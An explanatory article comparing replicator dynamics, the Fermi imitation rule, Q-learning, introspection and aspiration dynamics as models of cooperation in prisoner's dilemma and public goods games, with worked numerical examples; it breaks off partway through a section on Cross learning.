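# Imitation and individual learning in social dilemmas: what replicator dynamics and the Fermi rule leave out

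## How do the replicator equation, the Fermi rule and a learning agent each change behaviour?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviour spreads through a population when the payoff from each behaviour depends on what others do. It combines game theory, the mathematics of interdependent decisions, with Darwin's account of natural selection. The biologist John Maynard Smith and the population geneticist George Price began the field in 1973 with a paper on conflict between animals. Economists, anthropologists and physicists have since taken it up.

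Much of the work concerns cooperation. People and animals often help others at some loss to themselves. A simple reading of natural selection suggests that such behaviour should die out, because those who accept help without giving it do better.

Any model in this field needs a game, which lists who earns what for each combination of choices, and a rule for how behaviour changes in response to the payoffs. One such rule is reproduction, in which individuals who earn more leave more offspring, and the offspring behave as their parents did. Researchers usually express this with the replicator equation. Another is copying, in which a person sees someone doing better and does the same. This is usually expressed with the Fermi rule. A person can also learn alone, by trying things and repeating what worked. Many researchers now model this with Q-learning, an algorithm from computer science.

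### Two social dilemmas

In the strict sense, which goes back to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, a social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, distinguish this from a looser sense, which also includes games where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator and the only risk is that the other person doesn't cooperate.

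The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that most textbooks use, a player earns:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **You defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). If both players defect, however, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Most definitions also require that 2R exceed T + S. Here 6 exceeds 5, so two players who meet repeatedly do worse by taking turns exploiting each other, which gives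 each an average of 2.5 a round, than by always cooperating, which gives each 3.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. N players may each pay into a pot, a synergy factor r multiplies the pot, and all N players share it equally, whether or not they paid. If each contribution is 1, a player's payoff is:

payoff = (r/N) × (number of contributors) − (1 if the player contributed, 0 if not)

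With five players and r = 3, each player ends with 2 if all contribute one unit. If one player contributes nothing, that player gets 2.4 and the other four get 1.4. Each unit returns only 0.6 to its contributor, so a player always gets 0.4 more by keeping it. But if nobody contributes, everyone gets 0. This dilemma exists whenever r is between 1 and N.

Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, note that one round of the public goods game in a group of N amounts to each player playing a two-player game with each of the N − 1 others. In each two-player game, a cooperator pays a cost to give the partner a larger benefit. This equivalence holds if the pot's return grows in proportion to the number of contributors and anyone can meet anyone. The gain from defecting in these two-player games is the same whatever the partner does, whereas in the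 prisoner's dilemma above it is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

### The replicator equation

Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published the replicator equation in 1978 to add explicit change over time to Maynard Smith's ideas about stable behaviour. Under the equation, a behaviour's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average.

Suppose a very large population in which some individuals always cooperate and the rest always defect, and pairs meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns 3, and otherwise earns 0. A defector earns 5 with probability x and 1 otherwise. The average payoffs are therefore:

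f_C = 3x

f_D = 5x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 4x

Now let each type multiply at a rate per head equal to its payoff. The share of cooperators then changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(f_C − f_avg), where f_avg = x f_C + (1 − x) f_D

The average has to come off because x is a share: cooperators may be growing in number and still losing ground if defectors grow faster. A little algebra turns f_C − f_avg into (1 − x)(f_C − f_D). Since f_C − f_D = 3x − 1 − 4x = −(1 + x), the equation for this game is:

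dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)

At x = 0.9, cooperators earn 2.7, defectors earn 4.6 and the population average is 2.89. The equation gives dx/dt = −0.9 × 0.1 × 1.9 = −0.171. Because dx/dt is negative for every x between 0 and 1, cooperation shrinks from any mixed starting point. From x = 0.9, the share of cooperators falls to one half after about 1.3 units of time and to one per cent after about 5.3.

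The population's average payoff also falls, from 2.89 towards 1. Ronald Fisher, the statistician and biologist, proved that selection never lowers the average if a type's payoff does not depend on who else is around. His theorem does not apply in a social dilemma, because payoffs there depend on what others do. Selection favours whoever does better than their neighbours, and here that lowers everyone's payoff.

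The public goods game behaves the same way. The payoff difference is r/N − 1 for each unit contributed, so with five players and r = 3, dx/dt is −0.4x(1 − x), or −0.036 at x = 0.9.

The equation is at rest at x = 0 and at x = 1. Full cooperation is a resting point only in the sense that a pencil can stand on its tip, because any defectors at all will take over. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, call this conclusion "immediate and disappointing", and much of the field since has consisted of attempts to escape it. They list the assumptions that go into the equation:

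- the population is infinitely large, so luck plays no part;
- individuals meet at random, or each meets all the others, so that a behaviour earns its average payoff over the whole population;
- there are no mutations, so shares change through reproduction alone; and
- the change in a share is proportional to the payoff difference.

Allowing mutations changes little in the prisoner's dilemma. Hauert and McAvoy let each individual switch to the opposite behaviour at random with a small probability μ, which multiplies the equation's existing terms by 1 − μ and adds μ(1 − 2x). With μ = 0.01, the population settles at just under one per cent cooperators instead of none.

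The assumption about average payoffs matters more. It requires individuals to play many times before anyone reproduces or changes. If change comes after only a few games, who does well depends on chance encounters, and Roca and colleagues show that defectors can then take over even in a game where cooperating is always the better choice.

The replicator equation can also describe imitation, with no births involved. Suppose a player looks at one other player chosen at random and, if that player earned more, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference. Cooperators looking at defectors make up a fraction x(1 − x) of all encounters, and the payoff gap is 1 + x, so cooperation falls at a rate proportional to x(1 − x)(1 + x), which is the replicator equation. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, by Szabó and Fáth (2007), gives this derivation for any number of strategies.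 Economists have also proved that the equation describes the average path of one simple kind of individual learner, where x is that player's probability of cooperating.

Other models of reproduction give slightly different equations. In the Moran process, a standard biological model, one individual reproduces at each step with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. In a large population, the resulting rate of change is the replicator equation's rate divided by the average fitness. If fitness equals payoff, the rate becomes −0.059 at x = 0.9 and −0.077 at x = 0.1, so the poorer population now changes faster than the richer one. The resting points and their stability stay the same.

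### The Fermi rule

Under proportional copying, nobody copies a person who earned less, but real decisions are noisier. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998), the physicists Szabó and Tőke let players on a grid copy a neighbour with a probability that rises smoothly with the neighbour's payoff relative to their own, and included a noise term "to permit irrational choices". This function has the same form as the Fermi–Dirac distribution, which describes how particles fill energy levels. The economist Lawrence Blume had used a similar function in 1993 for players who weigh up every option instead of copying.

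Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took the rule off the grid and into a population where anyone can meet anyone. They call the process pairwise comparison. Each update goes as follows:

1. Pick one player at random. This player may switch.
2. Pick a second player at random, as a model.
3. The player copies the model's behaviour with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × (model's payoff − own payoff))).

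The selection intensity β sets how strongly payoff differences affect the decision to copy. At β = 0, the player copies with probability 1/2 whatever the payoffs. When β is very large, the player almost always copies someone who earned more and almost never copies someone who earned less. Szabó and Tőke used K = 1/β instead, so a larger K means more noise.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 players cooperate, with β = 1 and payoffs averaged over many games as before. An update can change behaviour only if the player and the model behave differently. The chance that the player is a cooperator and the model a defector is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the reverse is equally likely. The cooperator earns 1.9 less than the defector, so it copies the defector with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.9)) = 0.87. The defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.13, even though cooperators earn less. On average, each update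 changes the number of cooperators by 0.09 × (0.13 − 0.87) = −0.067.

In a very large population the randomness washes out. If one unit of time gives each player one chance to switch on average, the share of cooperators follows:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(f_C − f_D)/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, appears in the formula because it equals the difference between the two copying probabilities. Its S-shaped curve runs from −1 to 1 and is almost straight near zero. At x = 0.9 and β = 1, the formula gives −0.09 × tanh(0.95), or about −0.067, the same as counting individual updates gave.

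For small β, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, and the equation becomes

dx/dt ≈ (β/2) × x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

This is the replicator equation multiplied by a constant. A constant only changes the unit of time, so the two models trace the same path at different speeds. The match fails as β grows, as the rates at x = 0.9 show:

| β | Cooperator copies defector | Defector copies cooperator | Fermi rule, dx/dt | Replicator equation × β/2 |
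|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.0085 | −0.0086 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.13 | −0.067 | −0.086 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.090 | −0.855 |

Under the Fermi rule, copying can go no faster than unlike players meet, so its rate cannot exceed x(1 − x). Once β is large enough for copying to reach this limit, a payoff gap of 1.9 has the same effect as a gap of 19. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) makes the same point about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Of the four update rules it compares, only the Fermi rule does not reduce to a standard replicator equation in a large population, except when selection is weak.

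With only two behaviours, the Fermi rule and the replicator equation differ only in how fast behaviour changes. The hyperbolic tangent in the Fermi dynamics always has the same sign as the payoff difference, so cooperation declines in the prisoner's dilemma at every β above zero, and the two models have the same resting points.

The effect of β in the Fermi rule depends on the scale of the payoffs. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows that adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing, since only differences count, while multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. This matters when comparing papers, because some authors average payoffs over encounters and others, including Traulsen and colleagues, add them up. If each of 1,000 players meets all the others, β = 0.001 with summed payoffs produces about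 the same behaviour as β = 1 with averaged payoffs.

In a small population, a behaviour can take over by chance even if it earns less. Traulsen and colleagues found a formula for the probability that a given number of cooperators takes over. One of their examples is a population of 20 playing a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1. If half the players cooperate at the start, cooperation takes over half the time when payoffs have no effect (β = 0), about 11 per cent of the time at β = 0.01, and less than one time in a billion at β = 0.1. Under the replicator equation, which assumes an infinite population, cooperation can never take over in this game.

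Cooperation can survive on a grid, where players interact only with their neighbours, because cooperators can form clusters and earn most of their payoffs from one another. In Szabó and Tőke's simulations with K = 0.1, cooperators survived until the temptation to defect reached about 1.85 times the reward for mutual cooperation. Their game was milder because a player who met a defector lost nothing by cooperating instead of defecting, and each player also played against itself. Even so, the result shows that the collapse of cooperation under the Fermi rule depends on everyone mixing with everyone, not on copying alone.

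### Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike in reproduction or copying, individuals work out from their own results what is worth doing. They learn by trial and error, and actions that brought high rewards become more likely. Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, one of its best-known forms, in a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), as a way for a machine to learn to control a process without being told how the process works. Watkins and Dayan followed with a journal paper, *Q-learning* (1992).

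A Q-learning agent keeps a table of numbers. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates how much the agent can expect to earn in the long run by taking action a in state s. A state is whatever information the agent conditions its choice on, such as what both players did in the last round. After acting, the agent receives a payoff, finds itself in a new state s′, and revises the one entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + γ × (best Q-value available in s′) − Q(s, a)]

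The term in brackets is the surprise, which is the payoff the agent received, plus what it now expects to follow, minus what it expected before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the surprise moves the estimate. At α = 0.1, the estimate moves by a tenth of the surprise. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much future payoffs count relative to the present one.

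In a simple case with no states and γ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate payoff. Both estimates start at 0, and α = 0.1. If the agent defects against a cooperator and earns 5, its estimate for defecting, Q_D, becomes 0 + 0.1 × (5 − 0) = 0.5. Its estimate for cooperating, Q_C, stays at 0 because it did not cooperate.

The agent still needs a way to turn estimates into actions. Always taking the action with the highest estimate works badly, because the estimates start out as guesses. Suppose that the agent had begun by cooperating with a cooperator. Q_C would rise to 0.3 while Q_D stayed at 0, and the agent would then cooperate forever, even if every later partner defected. Each of those defections would give it a payoff of 0 and shrink Q_C by a tenth, but Q_C would stay above 0, so the agent would never try defecting and learn that it gives a higher payoff. An agent that happened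 to defect first would likewise keep defecting.

So the agent has to explore, meaning that it sometimes tries actions that do not look best. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, describe the two usual methods:

- **ε-greedy choice.** With a small probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimate.
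- **Boltzmann choice.** The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly random and a low one makes it nearly greedy.

Before the first step above, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and a Boltzmann agent with τ = 1 both cooperate with probability 0.5, if the ε-greedy agent breaks ties by tossing a coin. After that step, Q_D = 0.5 and Q_C = 0. The ε-greedy agent now cooperates with probability 0.05, since half of its random picks land on cooperation, while the Boltzmann agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5)), or about 0.38. The same lucky defection reduces cooperation much more in one agent than in the other, which is a reason to check the choice rule before comparing two simulations of "Q-learning".

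The Boltzmann agent could have met any of four outcomes in that first round:

| First round | Payoff | Estimate it changes | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, partner cooperates | 5 | Q_D = 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Defects, partner defects | 1 | Q_D = 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Cooperates, partner cooperates | 3 | Q_C = 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Cooperates, partner defects | 0 | Q_C = 0 | 0.50 |

The agent becomes more cooperative after mutual cooperation because 3 is more than it expected. Its update ignores the 5 it would have earned by defecting. In the last row, a player who cooperates and gets exploited earns 0, which matches the agent's starting estimate, so nothing changes. A copier under the Fermi rule who judged by that single round would compare its own 0 with its partner's 5 and, at β = 1, switch to defection with probability 0.993. An agent with a long history of meeting cooperators would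 expect about 3, so it would also respond, but its estimate would move only a tenth of the way towards 0.

Over time, the agent's estimates approach the actual payoffs. An agent that meets only cooperators will come to value defection at about 5 and cooperation at about 3. With τ = 1, it will still cooperate about 12 per cent of the time, because the temperature keeps it exploring however accurate its estimates become.

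For two actions, the Boltzmann formula is 1/(1 + exp(−(Q_C − Q_D)/τ)), which is the Fermi function with 1/τ in place of β. The two rules use this function differently. The Fermi rule applies it to the difference between two people's payoffs to give the probability that one imitates the other, whereas Q-learning applies it to the difference between one agent's own estimates for two actions to give the probability of choosing C. *Evolutionary games on graphs* similarly distinguishes copying, which limits a player to behaviours that somebody nearby already uses, from the rule that Blume used, under which a player weighs up the options and can choose any of them.

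States and the discount factor matter most when players meet repeatedly. If the state records what both players did last round, there are four states with two actions in each, so the agent stores eight values. Against a partner that cooperates if both players cooperated last round and defects otherwise, cooperating forever with γ = 0.9 is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 30. Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. An agent that has learned these values will cooperate. With γ = 0, it will compare only the immediate payoffs, 3 and 5, and defect. With these payoffs, the switch comes at γ = 0.5.

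The modeller chooses how much information the agent's state records. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, warn that an agent with too little information cannot respond to its surroundings, while one with too much may remember more than the real people it is meant to represent could.

Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning finds the best policy if the agent tries every action in every state often enough and its learning rate falls slowly towards zero. The proof applies only if the environment itself does not change. In a social dilemma where the partner is also learning, the payoff from each action shifts as the partner adapts, so the proof no longer applies, as Bloembergen and colleagues explain.

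### What each rule assumes

The rules require different information. A player using the Fermi rule must know what another player earned, which Fatima and colleagues point out is not always possible or reliable. In the replicator equation, more successful strategies spread through births and deaths, so individuals don't need to know anything. A Q-learning agent needs its own payoffs and whatever its states record about other players. Experiments are needed to find out whether people use this sort of information to decide.

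They also differ in whether a behaviour can come back once nobody uses it. If x reaches 0 in the replicator equation, it stays there. The same is true under the Fermi rule, since there is no cooperator left to copy. Researchers call such rules non-innovative. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014), by Cimini and Sánchez, puts reinforcement learning among the innovative rules, which can bring a lost strategy back. The replicator equation and the Fermi rule can do this only if a modeller adds random mutation, whereas Q-learning can do it because of how the agent chooses.

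| | Replicator equation | Fermi rule | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What changes** | The share of each behaviour in a population | One player's behaviour, by copying | One agent's estimates, and through them its choices |
| **Whose payoffs count** | The average for each behaviour, across the population | The player's own and one other player's | The agent's own |
| **Memory** | None beyond the current shares | None beyond the payoffs under comparison | One Q-value per action in each state; α sets how fast old payoffs fade |
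| **Foresight** | None | None | Set by γ; none at γ = 0 |
| **Exploration** | None, unless the modeller adds mutation | Copying errors when β is finite, but no untried actions unless the modeller adds mutation | Set by ε or τ |
| **Can an action that has died out return?** | No | No | Yes, as long as ε or τ is above zero |

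## When does copying the better-off work against the person who copies?

A player using the Fermi rule compares their payoff with somebody else's. A player who only wants to earn more needs to compare their current payoff with what they would earn by acting differently. Both comparisons favour defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the public goods game they can favour opposite actions, and people who copy the better-off then earn less than they could.

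### An example with five players

Five players each decide whether to put 1 into a pot, and two of them do. The synergy factor r is 6, so the pot grows from 2 to 12, and each player receives an equal share of 2.4. The three defectors earn 2.4, and the two cooperators, who each paid 1, earn 1.4.

A defector earns 1 more than a cooperator, so under the Fermi rule with β = 1, the defector copies the cooperator with probability 1/(1 + exp(1)) = 0.27. But if the defector contributed, the pot would grow to 18 and each share to 3.6. After subtracting the contribution, the player would earn 2.6, which is 0.2 more than before.

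Couto et al. (2022), in *Introspection dynamics*, built an update rule on this second comparison:

1. Pick one player at random.
2. The player picks one of their other available actions at random.
3. The player works out what that action would have earned if everyone else had acted as they did, and adopts it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × (that payoff − own payoff))).

The formula is again the Fermi function, but both payoffs now belong to the same player. In the example, the defector starts to contribute with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)) = 0.55.

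With r = 4, a unit in the pot returns only 0.8 to the person who paid it, and defecting is the better choice under either comparison:

| Two of five players contribute | r = 6 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A defector earns | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| A cooperator earns | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| A defector who switched would earn | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Chance that the defector switches, Fermi rule | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Chance that the defector switches, introspection | 0.55 | 0.45 |

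The Fermi rule gives 0.27 in both columns because every player receives the same share of the pot. When one player subtracts another's payoff from their own, the share cancels, leaving only the difference in their contributions. A cooperator therefore earns 1 less than a defector at any r. Under introspection, the share does not cancel, because contributing makes the pot bigger. The gain from contributing one unit is r/N − 1, which is 0.2 at r = 6 and −0.2 at r = 4.

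Q-learning is closer to introspection in this respect. If two of an agent's four partners always contribute and γ = 0, the agent's estimates will approach 2.6 for contributing and 2.4 for defecting. With Boltzmann choice and τ = 1, it will then contribute 55 per cent of the time, the same figure as above. The agent learns these values by trying both actions, whereas introspection assumes that a player can calculate the payoff from an action they did not take.

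Small differences in switching probabilities can lead to large differences in long-run cooperation. Suppose that a player whose turn it is to update adopts cooperation at random with probability 0.05, adopts defection at random with probability 0.05, and otherwise follows either the Fermi rule or introspection. With β = 1, the Fermi rule produces 14 per cent cooperators on average in the long run, whether r is 4 or 6. Introspection produces 46 per cent at r = 4 and 54 per cent at r = 6. At r = 6 the average payoff is five times the share of cooperators, so the copiers earn about 0.7 each and the introspective players about 2.7, compared with 5 if everyone contributed.

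### The cooperation ceiling

Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, proved that copying of this kind cannot raise cooperation above one half. Their theorem applies to games with any number of players and two actions, cooperate and defect. It has four conditions:

- In every mixture of cooperators and defectors, each defector earns more than each cooperator.
- The chance that a player changes action depends only on what people earn at that moment. It rises with the payoffs of those who already use the new action, and never rises with anyone else's.
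- The rule has no built-in preference for either action, and random mutation leads to each equally often.
- If everyone earned the same, the amount would not matter, and starting with more cooperators would never make the next step less cooperative.

When all four conditions hold, cooperators make up at most half of the population on average in the long run. The Moran process and the Fermi rule both meet the conditions on the update rule, as long as mutation favors neither strategy. The public goods game meets the condition on payoffs at any multiplication factor r, because all players receive the same share and only cooperators contribute. This holds even if some players contribute more than others.

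Since neither rule can bring back a lost action by itself, there is no long-run average to measure without mutation.

The proof compares the real process with neutral drift, which is what happens when payoffs do not affect who copies whom:

1. Take any mixture of players and give everyone the payoff of the worst-paid defector. This raises every cooperator's payoff and raises no defector's. Switches to cooperation become more likely, or at least no less likely, and switches to defection become no more likely. In the five-player example, a defector's chance of copying a cooperator rises from 0.27 to 0.5, and a cooperator's chance of copying a defector falls from 0.73 to 0.5.
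2. With equal payoffs, cooperation and defection differ only in name. Swapping the names leaves the process unchanged, so each action must have half the population on average.
3. Now run the real process and the neutral one side by side from the same starting point, and link their random draws. Because of the first step and the fourth condition, it is possible to link them so that anyone who cooperates in the real process also cooperates in the neutral one. The real process therefore cannot have more cooperators on average, and the neutral one has half.

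Under the Fermi rule, cooperation is highest, at one half, when β = 0 and payoffs do not affect copying. It falls as β rises, and most copiers cooperate much less than this maximum. In the five-player example, raising β from 1 to 10 cuts the long-run share of cooperators from 14 per cent to 5 per cent, so players do worse when they respond more strongly to payoffs.

In the Moran process, r does make a difference. If a player's fitness is 0.5 plus half the payoff, the two cooperators, who make up 40 per cent of the group, have 29 per cent of its total fitness at r = 4 and 32 per cent at r = 6. A larger pot adds the same amount to everyone's fitness, so the cooperators' cost is smaller relative to their fitness. Cooperation therefore rises with r, but a defector is always more likely to reproduce than a cooperator, and the share of cooperators never exceeds one half.

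### Aspiration dynamics and the parameter sweep

Aspiration dynamics requires less information than introspection. Each player has a target payoff, the aspiration level, and changes action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × (target − own payoff))). A player who falls short of the target will probably switch, and one who exceeds it will probably stay. Players don't need to know anyone else's payoff or what the other action would bring. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2014) analyses the rule in games with any number of players.

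A player can find the better action this way because players leave the better-paid action slightly less often, and so spend slightly more time in it. With the same five players, r = 6, β = 1 and a target of 2, a defector with two cooperating partners earns 2.4 and switches with probability 0.40. After switching, the player earns 2.6 and switches back with probability 0.35. At r = 4, the probability of switching is 0.60 for the defector and 0.65 for the cooperator, so players spend more time defecting. With the same mutation as before, the long-run share of cooperators is 52 per cent at r = 6 and 48 per cent at r = 4.

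The target also matters. If it is far above any possible payoff, everyone is dissatisfied whatever they do, and the cooperation rate settles near one half. Du and colleagues found that when r is below N, the target is very low and selection is strong, defectors take over because they are satisfied with their payoffs.

Foster and colleagues calculated the long-run share of cooperators under all four rules, in public goods games where players contribute different amounts. They covered groups of two to eight players, ten values of r from 0.5 to 1.5N, ten scales of contribution, four mutation rates and ten selection intensities, which makes 28,000 combinations for each rule. Aspiration dynamics also needs a target, and ten targets for each combination bring its total to 280,000. The percentages are the shares of combinations in which cooperators made up more than half of the population:

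| Rule | Combinations | r below N | r above N | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran process | 28,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fermi rule | 28,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Introspection | 28,000 | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Aspiration | 280,000 | 0% | 90% | 36% |

The figure of 36 per cent depends on which values of r the researchers chose, since four of the ten lay above N. The missing tenth above N comes from β = 0, one of the ten selection intensities, at which cooperation is exactly one half. For introspection this follows from a formula in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026), by the same three researchers. If mutation leads to each action with probability μ, a player who contributes α cooperates in the long run with probability

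μ + (1 − 2μ) / (1 + exp(−βα(r/N − 1)))

This is above one half whenever r exceeds N and β is above zero. Simulations with 100 players gave the same pattern, although under aspiration dynamics the value was only slightly above one half.

### What the ceiling does and doesn't cover

When r is above N, contributing gives a player a higher payoff whatever the others do, so the game is no longer strictly a social dilemma. The theorem shows that copiers can miss a gain open to each of them, but not that players who evaluate their own options escape a true dilemma. In the sweep, those players' contribution rate never exceeded one half when r was below N.

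Introspective players cooperate less in a true dilemma as they become better at following their own interest. In the five-player example, raising β from 1 to 10 cuts their long-run cooperation from 46 to 16 per cent at r = 4, but lifts it from 54 to 84 per cent at r = 6. Couto et al. found the same decline in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating gives the partner 1 and costs one player 0.6 and the other 0.1. At β = 5, the first player cooperates about 5 per cent of the time and the second about 38 per cent. As β grows very large, both always defect.

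Self-evaluation based on aspiration can be worse for cooperation than imitation. Du and colleagues compared the two when payoffs affect behaviour only weakly and groups form at random from a larger population. In one of their games, the people who do a job that benefits everyone split its cost. With groups of five, cooperation becomes the more common action under imitation once the benefit is about 2.3 times the cost, but under aspiration the benefit has to be 6.2 times the cost.

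When a group of ten loses everything unless enough members contribute, imitation can require a higher or lower r than aspiration, depending on how many contributors are needed. If four are needed, r must exceed 6 under imitation and about 5.3 under aspiration. If two are needed, it must exceed 8 under imitation and about 9.7 under aspiration.

#### Who is available to copy

In the model behind the ceiling, the whole population plays one game together, so players can only copy someone who shares their pot. Many models work differently. In *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2024), for example, the copier and the person they might copy each play in a randomly formed group, so their shares differ and r no longer cancels.

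Suppose that groups of N form at random from a population of Z, and that players compare average payoffs. Cooperators then earn more than defectors when r is above N(Z − 1)/(Z − N). With groups of five:

| Population | Cooperators earn more when r is above |
|---|---|
| 5 | never |
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 6 |
| 100 | 5.2 |
| Infinite | 5 |

With r = 6, copying leads players away from their own interest in a population of fewer than 25 and towards it in a larger one. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) gives the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors in an infinite population as r/N − 1 for each unit contributed, the same gain that an introspective player calculates. At β = 1, a defector comparing itself with a cooperator in that population would switch with probability 0.55 instead of 0.27.

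This helps explain why Couto et al. found little difference between imitation and introspection in most symmetric two-player games. Their imitators belonged to a population of 50, so they seldom copied their own partner. The exception was the snowdrift game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. There, introspection gave about 50 per cent cooperation whatever the payoffs, while under imitation cooperation changed gradually as the payoffs changed.

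The ceiling also doesn't apply to networks, where clustered cooperators can earn more than defectors, or to populations in which some members use introspection.

#### When people differ

Copying can also mislead because what benefits one person may not benefit another. Suppose that two people each gain 1 if at least one of them volunteers for a task, and that volunteering lowers the first person's payoff by 0.6 and the second's by 0.1. If only the second volunteers, the first earns 1 and the second 0.9.

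With β = 5, a volunteer using the Fermi rule would copy the other person with probability 0.62, after which nobody volunteers and both earn nothing. A volunteer using introspection compares the 0.9 earned by volunteering with the 0 earned by stopping, and stops with probability 0.01. Couto et al. found that under introspection, when selection is strong, the person with the lower cost always ends up as the volunteer. For similar reasons, *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* uses introspection to model people who play with different partners.

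### Firms that copy their most profitable rival

Vega-Redondo (1997, *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*) found a similar effect in a market where identical firms choose how much to produce and copy whichever firm made the most profit. The firms end up at the Walrasian outcome, where the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

Suppose three firms sell the same product, which costs 20 a unit to make, at a market price of 100 minus their total output. If each produces 20 units, the price is 40 and each earns 400. No firm can then raise its profit by changing only its own output.

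Now one firm raises its output to 25. The price falls to 35, and the firm's profit falls to 375. But its rivals' profits fall to 300, so it is now the most profitable firm and the others copy it. Once all three produce 25, each earns 125. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces most earns most, so copying pushes output up until profit reaches zero, at a total output of 80, or about 26.7 units each.

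Going back to the lower output is difficult. If one firm cuts its output from 26.7 to 20, its profit rises from 0 to about 133, but its rivals then earn about 178 each. The rivals therefore don't copy the cut, and the firm goes back to copying them. It is in the same position as a defector who would gain by contributing but would still earn less than the remaining defectors. Copying leaves the firms worse off and their customers better off, since the price falls from 40 to 20.

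Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to a wider class of games, including common-pool resource games, in which people draw on a shared stock such as a fishery.

As with public goods, the outcome depends on whom the players copy. In the economist Karl Schlag's model of imitation, people copy others who face the same decision elsewhere, not their direct rivals. The model predicts that firms in the same kind of market will settle where none can gain by changing its output alone, which is 20 units each in the example.

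The market result depends on the firms being identical. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) showed in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that with even the slightest difference in costs, the firms spend some of their time at every outcome in which they all produce the same amount. When the researchers ran the market as an experiment, however, the Walrasian outcome still predicted people's behavior well.

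## Is the replicator equation itself a model of individual learning?

In a five-player public goods game with r = 6, people who copy higher earners move towards defection, while people who compare their own options move towards contributing. Biologists wrote the replicator equation to describe births and deaths, and it can also describe copying, so it might seem to leave out individual learning.

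The strongest reply to the charge that the replicator equation ignores learning comes from the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that a simple trial-and-error learner also follows the equation if it learns in small steps. In their version, x is the probability that one player cooperates, not the share of cooperators in a population. They call the result "a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory". If they are right, a researcher who uses the equation is assuming a particular kind of learner.

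### Cross learning

The economist John Cross published this learning rule in 1973, building on work by the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller in the 1950s. A Cross learner stores only its policy, not estimates of what its actions are worth. After each round, it raises the probability of the action it just took, and the increase is larger when the payoff is higher.

Payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, so that the probabilities do too. Dividing the prisoner's dilemma payoffs by 5 gives 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. If the learner cooperates with probability x and receives payoff r, then:

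- after cooperating, new x = x + δ × r × (1 − x)
- after defecting, new x = x − δ × r × x

The step size δ, between 0 and 1, scales every change. Cross's original rule has δ = 1.

Suppose that the learner and its partner both cooperate with probability 0.9, and δ = 0.1. One round can change the learner's policy as follows:

| The learner | The partner | Chance | Payoff | New x | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
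| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.906 | +0.006 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0.09 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0.09 | 1 | 0.810 | −0.090 |
| Defects | Defects | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.882 | −0.018 |

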